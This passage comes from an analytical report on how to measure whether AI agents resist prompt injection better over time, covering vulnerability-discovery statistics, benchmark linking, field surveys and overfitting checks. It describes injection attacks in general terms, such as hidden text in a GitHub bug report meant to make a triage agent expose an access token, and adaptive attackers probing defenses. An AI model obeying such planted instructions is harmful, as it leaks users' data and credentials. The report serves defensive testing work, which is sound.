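Researchers have argued for two decades about whether finding and fixing vulnerabilities makes ordinary software safer. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla used a US government vulnerability database to test whether the rate at which vulnerabilities were found declined over time. The study tracked Windows NT 4.0 (111 vulnerabilities), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39) from their release. Neither a straight line nor a Goel-Okumoto curve showed a significant trend for any of the four products, and the Windows data were too irregular for the Goel-Okumoto curve to be fitted.

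Rescorla then grouped vulnerabilities by the year they first appeared in a product. Of the four groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in the rate of discovery. Pooling all 1,391 usable vulnerabilities produced a falling curve, in which attackers or researchers would find half of the vulnerabilities in just under three years. But the database covered only a few years, so it could not yet contain any old vulnerabilities for recent programs, and this alone would make the curve fall. Rescorla therefore treated the pooled figure as an overestimate of how fast vulnerabilities were running out.

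The conclusion was that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which is weaker than showing that the rate was constant. With only 39 vulnerabilities in FreeBSD, for example, a real decline could easily have gone unnoticed. The database also had poor records of which old versions each vulnerability affected, so many vulnerabilities looked younger than they were.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, responded with more careful data on a single product. They chose OpenBSD because its developers were known for their attention to security and had recorded every change to the code. Using that record, they traced 140 vulnerabilities, reported over seven and a half years, to the versions that introduced them. They then followed the 87 that were present at the start of the study, so that vulnerabilities in new code could not hide a decline in those reported in the old code.

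| Measure of the original vulnerabilities | Start or first half | End or second half |
|---|---|---|
| Number reported in each half of the study | 58 | 28 |
| Expected reports per day | 0.051 | 0.024 |
| Average time between reports at that rate | 20 days | 42 days |

A fall from 58 to 28 is too large to be luck. The Laplace test, which checks whether events bunch toward the beginning or the end of a period, also found a significant decline by the end of the sixth year. (The invented example passes the same test, with a score of about −2.5 against the usual threshold of −1.96.)

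Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original vulnerabilities by the end of the study. This estimate is less certain than the decline itself. Only one of the seven growth models they tried, a logarithmic one, was acceptable. In the usual form of that model, the number of vulnerabilities found grows without limit, so there is no final total from which to calculate a percentage.

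The improvement was also slow. Half of the original vulnerabilities that were discovered had survived for at least 2.6 years, even though the developers had already done an extensive security audit. The improvement depended on stable code, since at least 61% of the code in the last version had not changed since the first. A retrained language model has no comparable unchanged part to track, so a developer could not repeat this analysis on it.

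The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Rescorla failed to find a decline using poor data on four products, while Ozment and Schechter found one using better data on a fifth. The 22-year study of OpenBSD supports Ozment and Schechter's result. Together, the three studies make depletion plausible for old code under steady repair, but they do not justify assuming it for every product.

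### The dispute over effort

None of this shows that vulnerabilities became harder to find, because people may have stopped looking. If half of the researchers examining OpenBSD moved to other software, reports would fall by about half even if the code stayed the same. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they would need to divide the number of reports by the effort and skill behind them, and that the reports don't record either.

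Rescorla had the same problem in reverse, since growing interest in a product could hide a real decline. The only available measure of effort was the number of vulnerabilities found, which was also what the study was trying to explain. Rescorla noted that total reports across all products were fairly stable from 1999 to 2003, but a stable total doesn't show how much attention each product received.

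Later work suggests that this problem occurs in practice. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Apache Tomcat. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people contributing repairs rose and fell in proportion to the number of repairs. The additional people may have found more faults, or they may have joined because there were more faults to repair. Either way, a falling number of repairs is poor evidence that few faults are left.

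Counting can also miss improvements. OpenBSD's developers added protections that made many vulnerabilities less harmful without removing them, and Ozment and Schechter's counts don't reflect these. Restricting an agent's permissions has the same effect. If an agent can no longer send money to strangers, an attacker may still get it to obey a planted instruction, so the number of breaks stays the same even though the possible damage is smaller. A count of breaks should therefore come with a measure of what each one allowed the attacker to do.

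### Using attacker effort in place of time

Calendar time is a poor scale for attacks, although it suits machines that wear out. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, the software reliability specialist Bev Littlewood and colleagues explored the analogy between a system failure and a security breach, and called their work "somewhat tentative." The aim was to measure security as engineers measure reliability, for example by how often breaches occur. Researchers in this field proposed replacing time with the effort an attacker spends. A system would then be more secure if a breach took more effort on average, regardless of how many people were attacking it that month.

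Effort is hard to define. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* notes that it would have to include the attacker's education, skill and experience as well as the work itself. An hour of an expert's work represents a different amount of effort from an hour of a beginner's, and there is no obvious way to convert between them. Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, in *On measurement of operational security*, ran a pilot experiment to find out whether data on effort could be collected in practice.

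Attack effort is much easier to control for prompt injection than it was for operating systems, because testers can give an automated attacker a fixed budget. The average number of attempts before the first successful attack is a simple effort-based measure, and it doesn't depend on how many people took an interest in the product.

However, the result applies only to one attack program. Human attackers differ in skill, and counting their attempts doesn't correct for this. The Arena's organizers acknowledge that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. If those participants had left halfway through, the success rate per attempt would probably have fallen even if the models hadn't changed.

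### How far researchers have applied these models to AI

The closest published uses of reliability growth models are on other AI systems. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) reviews the methods and treats retraining a model, revising a policy or tightening a permission as equivalent to a repair. It discusses a 2025 experiment in which researchers attacked an image classifier with deliberately distorted pictures, retrained it and fitted growth models to the number of misclassified images. The growth models tracked the errors better when they included details such as the strength and mix of the attacks, which supports recording the attacker's method along with each break. But an image classifier uses no tools and reads no email, so the experiment only loosely resembles a prompt injection test.

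Their own calculation uses reports from companies testing self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. An event is a disengagement, in which the car leaves autonomous mode, and the scale is miles driven. The table gives the estimated month-to-month change in events per mile.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% (not clearly different from zero) |
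| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% (not clearly different from zero) |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove much further. Attempts play the same role in prompt injection as miles do in driving. If a developer reports that outsiders found 20 weaknesses last year and 12 this year, that shows very little without the number of attempts in each year.

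Waymo's result also shows how clustering can create the appearance of progress. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as a Poisson model allows. The decline looked weakly convincing under the ordinary Poisson formula, but not after Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra variation. Prompt injections are likely to cluster even more, because one reusable discovery can lead to a burst of successes, so analysts should make the same correction.

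Pan and colleagues argue that the same formulas could be used for agents that call tools, if developers recorded each event along with the number of tasks or tool calls, the model version and the safeguards in force. The public collection of datasets they use has no such records for language model agents, and they call this lack of field data the main obstacle. Until developers publish these records, outsiders cannot check a claim that a product has fewer and fewer weaknesses left.

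### Estimating the chance of an undiscovered attack type

A tester can estimate how much an attack campaign has missed with a simpler method that needs no growth curve. Alan Turing devised it while working on codebreaking during the war, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Ecologists use it to estimate how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a species they haven't seen.

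For attacks, the tester sorts the successful attempts into types and counts the types that succeeded exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is:

chance that the next attempt reveals a new type = types seen exactly once ÷ total attempts

The last attempt in a test reveals a new type only if no other attempt produced that type, meaning the type appears exactly once. Any attempt could have come last, so the share of attempts whose type appears exactly once estimates how often a final attempt reveals a new type.

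Suppose 4,000 attempts against an unchanged defense reveal 49 types of successful attack, and 24 of these types appear only once. If the tester continues with the same kind of attempts, the estimated chance that the next one reveals a new type is 24 ÷ 4,000, or 0.6%. This estimate doesn't measure how many types are left or how harmful they are.

Testers should freeze the defense while they collect data for a Good-Turing estimate, whereas a growth model assumes that the developer repairs each weakness after an attack first exploits it. If the developer made those repairs while testers collected the Good-Turing data, no type could appear twice, so all 49 would count as seen once and the estimate would be 1.2% however few weaknesses were left.

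The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. In the Arena, the organizers had already removed exact duplicates, so if each distinct text were a type, practically every success on a given model and scenario would be new, and the method would predict that the next success would be too. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks into 27 broad strategies, and the three most successful each appeared in thousands of attempts. If each strategy were a type, few or none would appear only once, and the estimate would be close to zero. Neither estimate is useful, so testers need types of intermediate size, for example by grouping attacks that a single repair would stop.

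### How adaptive search distorts the estimate

The Good-Turing formula assumes that every attempt comes from the same distribution. Adaptive attackers violate this assumption because they deliberately return to whatever has worked. Suppose the attacker in the example repeats each of the 24 attack types seen once, to confirm that it works, and all 24 succeed again. Every type has now appeared at least twice, so the estimate drops from 0.6% to zero, even though the defense hasn't changed and the attacker has learned nothing about what is left to find.

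Marcel Böhme and colleagues studied this problem in fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to software to try to crash it. Modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and build new ones from them, so the chance of hitting a particular undiscovered error rises as the collection grows. Böhme and colleagues call the result adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing seriously underestimated the remaining risk, so an engineer who relied on them to decide when to stop testing could stop far too early.

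A prompt injection attacker who learns from near misses is in the same position as the fuzzer. Failed attempts may bring the attacker closer to a new type of attack, but the formula counts them only as more evidence that no new types remain to be found.

Testers can avoid much of this bias by counting whole attack runs instead of attempts. They run the attacker many times, with the same budget and no memory of earlier runs, and record which types each run finds. The attacker can adapt within a run because the runs remain independent of each other. To estimate how many new types the next run would find, testers divide the number of types found in exactly one run by the total number of runs. If 30 types each appeared in only one of 20 runs, one more run should reveal about 1.5 new types.

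Repeating this for each version would show whether a fresh attacker with a fixed budget finds fewer new ways past the defense. It would still miss any type of attack that this attacker could not invent.

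## Keeping results comparable while attacks change

Attackers keep changing their methods, so a fixed test becomes less relevant each year. CAISI calls security testing of AI "a continuously moving target." But a tester who replaces the attacks can no longer compare new results directly with old ones.

### What can change

Attackers may invent a new method, or keep their old methods but use them in different proportions, for example by sending fewer poisoned emails and planting more text in code. The agent may also gain an ability that gives attackers a new target, even if they write their attacks as before.

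*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes an attack on Google's Gemini CLI project. In July 2026, someone hid text in a bug report on the code-sharing site GitHub to try to make the agent that checks for duplicate reports use its command-line tool to expose an access token. The same report would have been harmless before the project gave that job to an agent.

When an agent gains an ability, testers should compare the old and new versions in two ways. The first comparison uses only tasks that both versions can do, and shows whether the new version resists attacks better. The second covers everything each version can do, because an agent that resists attacks better can still be more dangerous if it can now make payments.

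Machine learning researchers use the term concept drift when the data a system receives changes in ways that make its training out of date. The causes often have nothing to do with the system, as when a store's shoppers buy different things in December. But releasing a security defense can itself cause drift, because attackers abandon the attacks it blocks and look for others. The better a defense works against the attacks its developer collected, the sooner those attacks stop representing the ones it will face.

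Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* describes a contest in which participants attacked an email assistant. The first round, which ended in February 2025, drew 370,724 submissions. For the second round, the organizers added a blocklist designed to stop the first round's successful attacks and paraphrases of them. Rerunning the first round's attacks would therefore almost certainly have shown a large improvement, so testing whether the assistant had become harder to break required new attacks.

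### Testing in time order

Testers can measure how well a defense holds up by freezing it on a known date, testing it against attacks that appear later, and grouping the results by how long after the freeze each attack appeared. Researchers have shown how much difference this makes for malware classifiers, which are programs that sort harmful software from harmless software.

Papers on Android malware had reported F1 scores as high as 0.99. F1 combines the share of malware that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers had usually mixed apps from all years, trained on most of them and tested on the rest. Because malware comes in families of similar programs, a classifier tested this way has usually been trained on relatives of the test malware, including some that appeared after it.

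Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They trained classifiers on the apps from 2014 and tested them on each month of the next two years, following three rules:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- The harmful and harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates, or the classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones.
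- The share of malware in the test must match the share in real use, which they estimated at 10%.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the work to 259,230 apps and four years of testing. The table compares F1 scores from tests that mixed dates with those from tests in time order.

| Classifier | Study | Mixed dates | Time order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Pendlebury and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.58 |
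| MaMaDroid | Pendlebury and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Drebin | Kan and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| DeepDrebin | Kan and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Testing in time order also changed which classifier looked best. In the two-year test, Drebin did better than DeepDrebin, a neural network, for the first few months, but DeepDrebin scored higher over the full two years (0.64 against 0.58). In the four-year test, which used a different sample of apps, Drebin scored higher. Testers should publish the result for each period, since an average depends on how long the test lasts.

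The people who wrote this malware probably weren't trying to evade these research programs. But attackers study popular AI agents, so a prompt injection defense could become outdated faster.

Suppose a developer freezes one version of an agent in January and another in July, and testers get these attack success rates (ASRs):

| When the attacks first appeared | January version | July version |
|---|---|---|
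| Before the freeze | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 1 to 3 months after | 3% | 3% |
| 4 to 6 months after | 6% | 6% |

The July version looks twice as good on attacks that existed before its release, but new attacks break it as often as new attacks broke the January version. The developer may only be catching up with known attacks, or the July version may be better but face stronger attackers. Testers can check the second explanation by running the later attacks on the January version too, as in the crossed tests described earlier.

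For this to work, testers have to date each attack by when its family first appeared, not by its latest rewording. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Google generates variants of newly discovered attacks and splits them into training and validation sets. If variants of one attack end up in both sets, the results will have the same flaw as the malware tests with mixed dates. Gavish doesn't say whether Google keeps variants together.

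Google also updates the attacks it uses to measure its defenses, and runs each test with and without the defense. This shows how much the defense helps against the current attacks. But if the attack success rate is lower next quarter, that may be because the new attacks are weaker.

### Correcting for a different mix of attacks

Changing the mix of cases in a test can change its result even when nothing else changes. Pendlebury and colleagues trained the malware classifier MaMaDroid on a set that was 90% malware and tested it in time order. Its F1 score was 0.30 when 10% of the test apps were malware and 0.96 when 90% were. The classifier caught about the same share of malware in both tests, but the second test had fewer harmless apps to flag by mistake, so a larger share of the alarms were correct.

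An average ASR has a similar problem if some kinds of attack succeed more often than others. In this invented example, the new version resists both kinds of attack better than the old one, but its overall ASR is higher because the new test contains more of the attacks that usually work.

| | Old version, old test | New version, new test |
|---|---|---|
| ASR for poisoned web pages | 2% | 1.5% |
| ASR for poisoned code files | 10% | 8% |
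| Share of attacks that use web pages | 80% | 40% |
| Share of attacks that use code files | 20% | 60% |
| Overall ASR | 3.6% | 5.4% |

To correct for this, testers choose one mix and apply it to both versions:

reweighted ASR = (share of web attacks × web ASR) + (share of code attacks × code ASR)

The new version has a lower ASR with either mix. With the old mix, its ASR is 0.8 × 1.5% + 0.2 × 8%, or 2.8%, compared with 3.6% for the old version. With the new mix, its ASR is 5.4%, compared with 6.8% for the old version.

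The choice of mix matters more when a new version improves against one kind of attack and gets worse against another. If the new version's rates were 1% for web pages and 12% for code files, its ASR would be 3.2% with the old mix, better than the old version's, and 7.6% with the new mix, worse than the old version's. In that case, testers should report the ASR for each kind of attack and say which mix they expect the agent to face.

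Reweighting can also magnify the effect of chance. If the old test included only 20 attacks through code files, one extra success would raise the ASR for that category by 5 points. With a weight of 60% on that category, the same success would raise the old version's overall ASR by 3 points.

Weighting cannot correct for an untested category, because there is no success rate to multiply by the weight. Suppose the new version has an ASR of 2.8% on the tested categories, and 10% of real attacks now use images, which the test left out. Its overall ASR could be from 2.5%, if no image attacks succeed, to 12.5%, if they all do. Attackers who discover that images work will use them more, so that upper limit will soon be out of date. The only solution is to test both versions with images.

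### Linking an old benchmark to its replacement

When testers replace a whole benchmark, they can connect the old and new results by running at least one version on both benchmarks. Suppose version A has an ASR of 10% on the old benchmark and version B has 4%. On the new benchmark, B has 12% and version C has 6%. Listing only the latest score for each version would give 10%, 12% and 6%, which makes B look worse than A. But each version had a lower ASR than the previous one when both were tested on the same benchmark.

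To estimate what C would have scored on the old benchmark, testers can use odds, which are the successes divided by the failures:

1. On the new benchmark, the odds of success are 0.136 against B (12 ÷ 88) and 0.064 against C (6 ÷ 94).
2. C's odds are therefore 0.468 times B's.
3. On the old benchmark, the odds against B are 0.0417 (4 ÷ 96). Multiplying by 0.468 gives 0.0195 for C.
4. Converting back to a percentage gives 0.0195 ÷ 1.0195, or about 1.9%.

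On the old scale, the ASR has fallen from 10% to 4% to about 1.9%. If each of the three results used in the calculation came from 500 independent attempts, the plausible range for C would be roughly 1.0% to 3.6% from chance alone.

The calculation assumes that C's advantage over B is the same on both benchmarks. Testers can partly check this by running A on the new benchmark. If A scores 25%, B's odds are 0.41 times A's on the new benchmark and 0.375 times A's on the old one, close enough to support a link. If A scores 13%, B has almost no advantage over A on the new benchmark, so the two benchmarks measure different things and a link would be misleading.

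Testers also need to link the two benchmarks before the old one becomes too easy. If no attack succeeds against B on the old benchmark, B's odds are zero, and the calculation will give zero for every later version, however badly it does on the new benchmark.

### Anthropic's change of benchmark in 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it replaced Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark with the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark as its main comparison with other companies' models.

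| | Agent Red Teaming | Indirect Prompt Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 19 | 28 |
| Kinds of agent | Agents with ordinary tools | Agents with ordinary tools, coding agents and agents that operate a computer |
| Attempts for which Anthropic reports the ASR | 1, 10 and 100 | 1, 10 and 15 |

Anthropic ran Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 on both benchmarks, which could help link the two sets of results, but it warns that Sonnet 4.6's result on the new benchmark isn't directly comparable with the others. The new benchmark's attacks come from a competition in which participants attacked Sonnet 4.6, so some were written against that model, while none were written against Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5.

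Without Sonnet 4.6, only two models were tested on both benchmarks, and they scored about the same as each other on each one. Testers could use either model for the calculation, but they couldn't tell from the pair whether a large difference on one benchmark would also appear on the other. Both models also scored near the best possible on the old benchmark, so a few lucky attacks could change their odds a lot.

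Anthropic's own results give another reason to doubt the link. In a one-week bug bounty with 11 other scenarios, expert attackers had these success rates:

| Kind of agent | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Reduction in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3.3% | 0.1% | 34-fold |
| Operating a computer | 0.45% | 0.07% | 6-fold |
| Ordinary tools | 0.83% | 0.35% | 2.4-fold |

Sonnet 5's improvement was much larger for coding than for ordinary tools. A benchmark that includes coding would therefore show a bigger improvement than one that doesn't, and the calculation would wrongly apply that bigger improvement to the old benchmark. There were only three or four scenarios of each kind, so the exact reductions are uncertain, but the gap is too wide to safely assume they are equal.

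The published overlap therefore allows a rough conversion between the benchmarks for one or ten attempts, but not a reliable link. The fall from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 on the new benchmark can't be converted to the old one's scale, because those figures are for 15 attempts and Anthropic did not report 15-attempt results on the old benchmark. A better link would need results on both benchmarks from an older, weaker model that took no part in the competition, with separate results for the scenarios that use ordinary tools.

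### Attacks found in real use

Attacks found outside tests can show which methods and targets a test should include. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Including two smaller sources, they confirmed 15,387 injections, of which only 13 tried to extract private data or hidden instructions. The most common aim, with 8,469 cases, was to make AI systems that collect web content produce garbage. Many site owners used injections to protect their content or detect bots.

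Google searched several editions of the same archive and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't publish the number of injections, and the rise could easily be chance if the counts were small, such as 25 and 33. Most of the injections were simple, and many looked like experiments or pranks. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites.

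Nakibly and Babo examined 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub. They found 2,281 with hidden text aimed at AI agents, but only 43 of these were attacks. Most of the rest came from projects giving instructions to their own agents. The table covers new bug reports and proposed code changes, which the researchers collected in full for four months.

| Month in 2026 | Items with hidden text for AI, per million | Attacks |
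|---|---|---|
| June | 7.0 | 15 |
| July | 9.2 | 5 |
| August | 14.7 | 8 |
| September | 15.4 | 4 |

Hidden instructions to AI more than doubled, but the number of attacks shows no clear trend. One account posted 11 of June's 15 attacks on a single day.

These counts also depend heavily on how researchers search. A search for known phrases misses new methods, which are the ones testers most need to learn about. It also finds many harmless pages that discuss prompt injection. When Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub data for 3,721 phrases, 116 of the 123 candidates left after filtering were false alarms. They switched to searching for hidden text, but that misses attacks written in plain sight.

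AI classifiers can distort the count even more. The one Nakibly and Babo used labeled 1,019 items as attacks in the last stage before human review. Only 32 were real, and it had put the other 11 real attacks in a different category. Publishing its count would have overstated the true total of 43 by a factor of about 24.

Attacks can appear to increase over time because older ones have been deleted. By November 10, 2026, 8 of the 43 attacks had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5 of 200 sampled items in which projects instructed their own agents. A search limited to what is still online would miss more of the older attacks than the newer ones. Khodayari and colleagues' data has a similar limit. Of the pages that contained injections in October 2025 and had an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained them then. This shows that many injections last, but not that their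 number grew, because the sample excludes pages whose injections were removed before October 2025.

Reporting adds further bias. Companies learn mainly about the attacks that they or their users notice, and a good injection leaves no visible sign. Rewards for finding weaknesses also attract researchers to famous products. Of the 43 GitHub attacks, 19 targeted projects run by large AI or technology companies, and 6 sent data to services that researchers often use to prove an attack worked. The published searches cover public pages, so they don't measure attacks in private email.

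Counting attempted attacks doesn't measure how often they succeed. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks on five models, one small model carried out 19% of them, and none succeeded after the researchers removed the hidden comments. A defense that stops every attack found so far on GitHub may still fail against a skilled attacker.

### Choosing a source for a time series

Testers can track progress with fixed tests, recurring competitions, bug bounties (programs that pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses) or field monitoring. These methods differ in what stays the same between measurements.

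| Source | What testers can hold fixed | What still changes | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | Attacks, scenarios and judge | The attacks become older, and developers may train on them | Checking that old weaknesses haven't returned |
| Recurring competition | Rules, prizes and some scenarios | The participants and their skill | Comparing versions against new human attacks |
| Bug bounty | Rules and payments | How many people look, and where | Discovering new methods |
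| Field monitoring | The search method | Attackers, websites and what people delete | Learning which methods attackers use, and how often |

A fixed test gives the most comparable results over time, but it covers a shrinking share of current attacks. It can show little more than that a developer has blocked last year's attacks. Ordinary bug bounties are worse for measuring attack success rates, because researchers usually don't report their failed attempts.

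Competitions come closest to measuring what developers claim, provided each round includes an unchanged defense from the round before. Microsoft's second round reused two scenarios but changed the defenses, the instructions to the model and the prize money, and participants could build on what they had learned in the first round. Any of these changes might explain a drop in successful attacks. Including one of the first round's defenses unchanged would have shown how much harder or easier the new round was.

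Anthropic's one-week bug bounty worked more like such a competition. Attackers faced Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 under the same rules, without knowing which model was which. They succeeded in 1.41% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.19% against each of the other two. If the next event includes Sonnet 5 in the same configuration, testers can link the two rounds as they would link two benchmarks.

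Field monitoring can supply the weights for the competition's results. If attacks through code files rise from 20% to 60% of those found in real use, testers can reweight the results for every version in the series to match the new mix. They should do this only if the method of finding attacks stayed the same, because a scanner that improves at reading code will also find more attacks in code files.

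## Checking for overfitting to known attacks

A defense overfits when it improves against the attacks its developer has seen but gains little against others. From one version to the next, the attack success rate (ASR) falls on the seen attacks but stays the same on comparable unseen ones. If the overfitting is partial, the ASR also falls on the unseen attacks, but by less.

The unseen attacks have to be about as strong as the known ones, because stronger attacks succeed more often against any defense. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test built from web pages, ran a fixed set of injections on 1,024 tasks, and they succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of the tasks, depending on the model. When an attacker could revise the injections over up to 64 attempts, they succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%. The fixed test understated the risk, but the gap doesn't show that any of the seven models was overfitted. To show that,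 testers would need to know how an earlier version of the same model did against both kinds of attack.

### How a defense comes to fit the test

The most direct way to overfit to known attacks is to train on the attacks used in the test. This can happen by accident. *AutoPI* notes that teams reuse successful attacks both to train the next model and to test the next defense. Variants of one attack can also end up in both the training and test sets.

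A developer can also overfit without training on the test, by using it to choose between versions. Suppose a developer builds ten candidates that all have a true ASR of 2%, tests each with 1,000 independent attempts and releases the one with the best score. That score will average a little under 1.4% through luck alone, and the released version would average 2% on a fresh test.

Competitions can also lead to overfitting. If the organizers give a developer the attacks that worked on its models, the developer can fix those weaknesses, which is good for users. But rerunning the same attacks on the next model then mainly tests whether the fixes worked.

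Finally, testers can build the test from attacks that worked on older models. This makes a new version look better even if its developer has never seen the attacks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attack texts work on the old version and 50 work on the new one, but only 10 work on both. If a tester keeps only the 50 that work on the old version, 10 of them, or 20%, will work on the new one. The ASR appears to have fallen from 100% to 20%, although the versions are equally vulnerable. Running the 50 attacks that work on the new version against the old one would reveal the mistake, because only 20% of those would work too.

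An adaptive attacker reduces this bias but may not remove it. Kurakin and colleagues gave their attacker strategies that came from attacks on an older Gemini model, so those strategies may have suited older models better than new ones.

### What image recognition shows about reuse

Researchers who study image classifiers have faced both problems. Attackers can change an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, and many defenses against this did well in their developers' own tests. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from papers accepted at a leading conference. Seven worked mainly by hiding the information that standard attacks use to search for such changes. Attacks designed to get around this broke six of the seven completely and one partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*,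 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 more, even though most of the developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves.

The other precedent is more reassuring. For years, researchers had compared classifiers on the same test images from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, and many people suspected that the classifiers had become fitted to those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the classifiers that had done best on the old images generally did best on the new ones too.

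The later classifiers gained slightly more on the new images than on the old ones, whereas overfitting from years of reuse should have made them gain less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder, which lowered every score. So neither heavy reuse of a test nor a worse score on its replacement is enough to show overfitting.

This is only partly reassuring for prompt injection. ImageNet researchers didn't train on the test images, but developers of prompt injection defenses often train on attacks much like the ones in the test. Photographs also don't change when classifiers improve. In *BrowseSafe++*, the ranking of models changed between the fixed and revised attacks. Kimi K2 tied for the second-lowest ASR on the fixed attacks, at 0.59%, and had the highest on the revised ones, at 95.41%. Its low ASR on the fixed attacks may be luck, since 0.59% is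 only six successful attacks. But Claude Sonnet 5 came fourth on the fixed attacks, with 21 successful attacks against it, and had by far the lowest ASR on the revised ones.

### Comparing the fall on known and held-out attacks

To measure overfitting, testers can compare how much the ASR fell on known attacks with how much it fell on held-out attacks, which played no part in building, training or selecting the defense. Before development begins, they should sort the attacks into families, randomly set aside half the families, and keep those from the people building the defense. Random assignment makes the two halves comparable, apart from chance differences.

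In this invented example, each percentage comes from 1,000 scenarios with one attempt each.

| Attacks | Old version | New version | Fall in ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
| Held out | 10% | 7% | 3 points |

The falls differ by 5 points. If the four results are independent, the standard error of that difference is:

√[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ 1,000] = 1.6 points

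The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 1.8 to 8.2 points. This interval excludes zero, so the new version has probably overfitted. The new version has probably also improved, because the interval for the held-out fall alone, 0.6 to 5.4 points, excludes zero too. A developer who reported only the known attacks would claim an 80% reduction, although the reduction on held-out attacks was 30%.

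With 200 scenarios per result, the interval for the difference would run from −2.1 to 12.1 points, so the test couldn't show whether the defense had overfitted. Some agent tests are even smaller. Anthropic's browser test, for example, has 129 scenarios. If testers run both versions on the same scenarios, they can resample by scenario, as described earlier, which usually gives a narrower interval. But if the held-out attacks belong to only five families, testers have to resample whole families, and the interval may become much wider.

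Subtracting percentages is misleading when the two sets of attacks start at different rates. Suppose the ASR on held-out attacks had fallen from 4% to 0.8%. That is a smaller drop in percentage points than the known attacks' drop from 10% to 2%, but both are reductions of four fifths, so there would be no sign of overfitting. Testers can instead compare the share of the old ASR that remains. In the table, that share is 20% on known attacks and 70% on held-out ones. The ratio of the second share to the first is 3.5, with a 95% interval of about 2.0 to 6.1.

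Once a developer changes a defense in response to its results on held-out attacks, those attacks are no longer held out, and testing the next version requires a new set.

### Six checks, from weakest to strongest

The kinds of overfitting testers can detect depend on what they hold out. In the table, a version passes a check if its ASR falls about as much on the held-out material as on the known attacks.

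| Check | What passing makes unlikely | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New wording of known attacks | The defense recognizes only exact texts | It recognizes only the families it has seen |
| Held-out attack families | It recognizes only those families | It depends on familiar tasks or tools |
| Held-out scenarios | It works only on familiar tasks or tools | It fits one team's software, judge and style of attack |
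| A different benchmark | It fits one team's test | Both benchmarks use old, fixed attacks |
| An independent adaptive attacker | It works only against the attackers used in development | The new attacker is weak or misses a technique |
| Attacks made after release | The developer had already seen the attacks | Attackers may improve later |

The order is approximate because a very unusual family of attacks can be a harder check than a second benchmark that resembles the first. Each check also requires results from the older version for comparison.

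Testing a defense on reworded attacks detects only the crudest overfitting, because a language model can produce a thousand paraphrases of the same trick. Holding out whole families of attacks is more informative, provided the families really differ. Where an injection appears can matter as much as the technique it uses. *AutoPI* reports that when Anthropic trained a model to recognize injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted. A test that covered only tool results would have shown the improvement and missed the regression.

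Overfitting can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) points out that the training data for the defenses SecAlign and StruQ consists largely of conflicting instructions and attempts to override the system. A model trained on this data may handle harmless reasoning tasks badly because they look unlike what it was trained on. Testers should therefore include ordinary tasks on new subjects in the held-out set.

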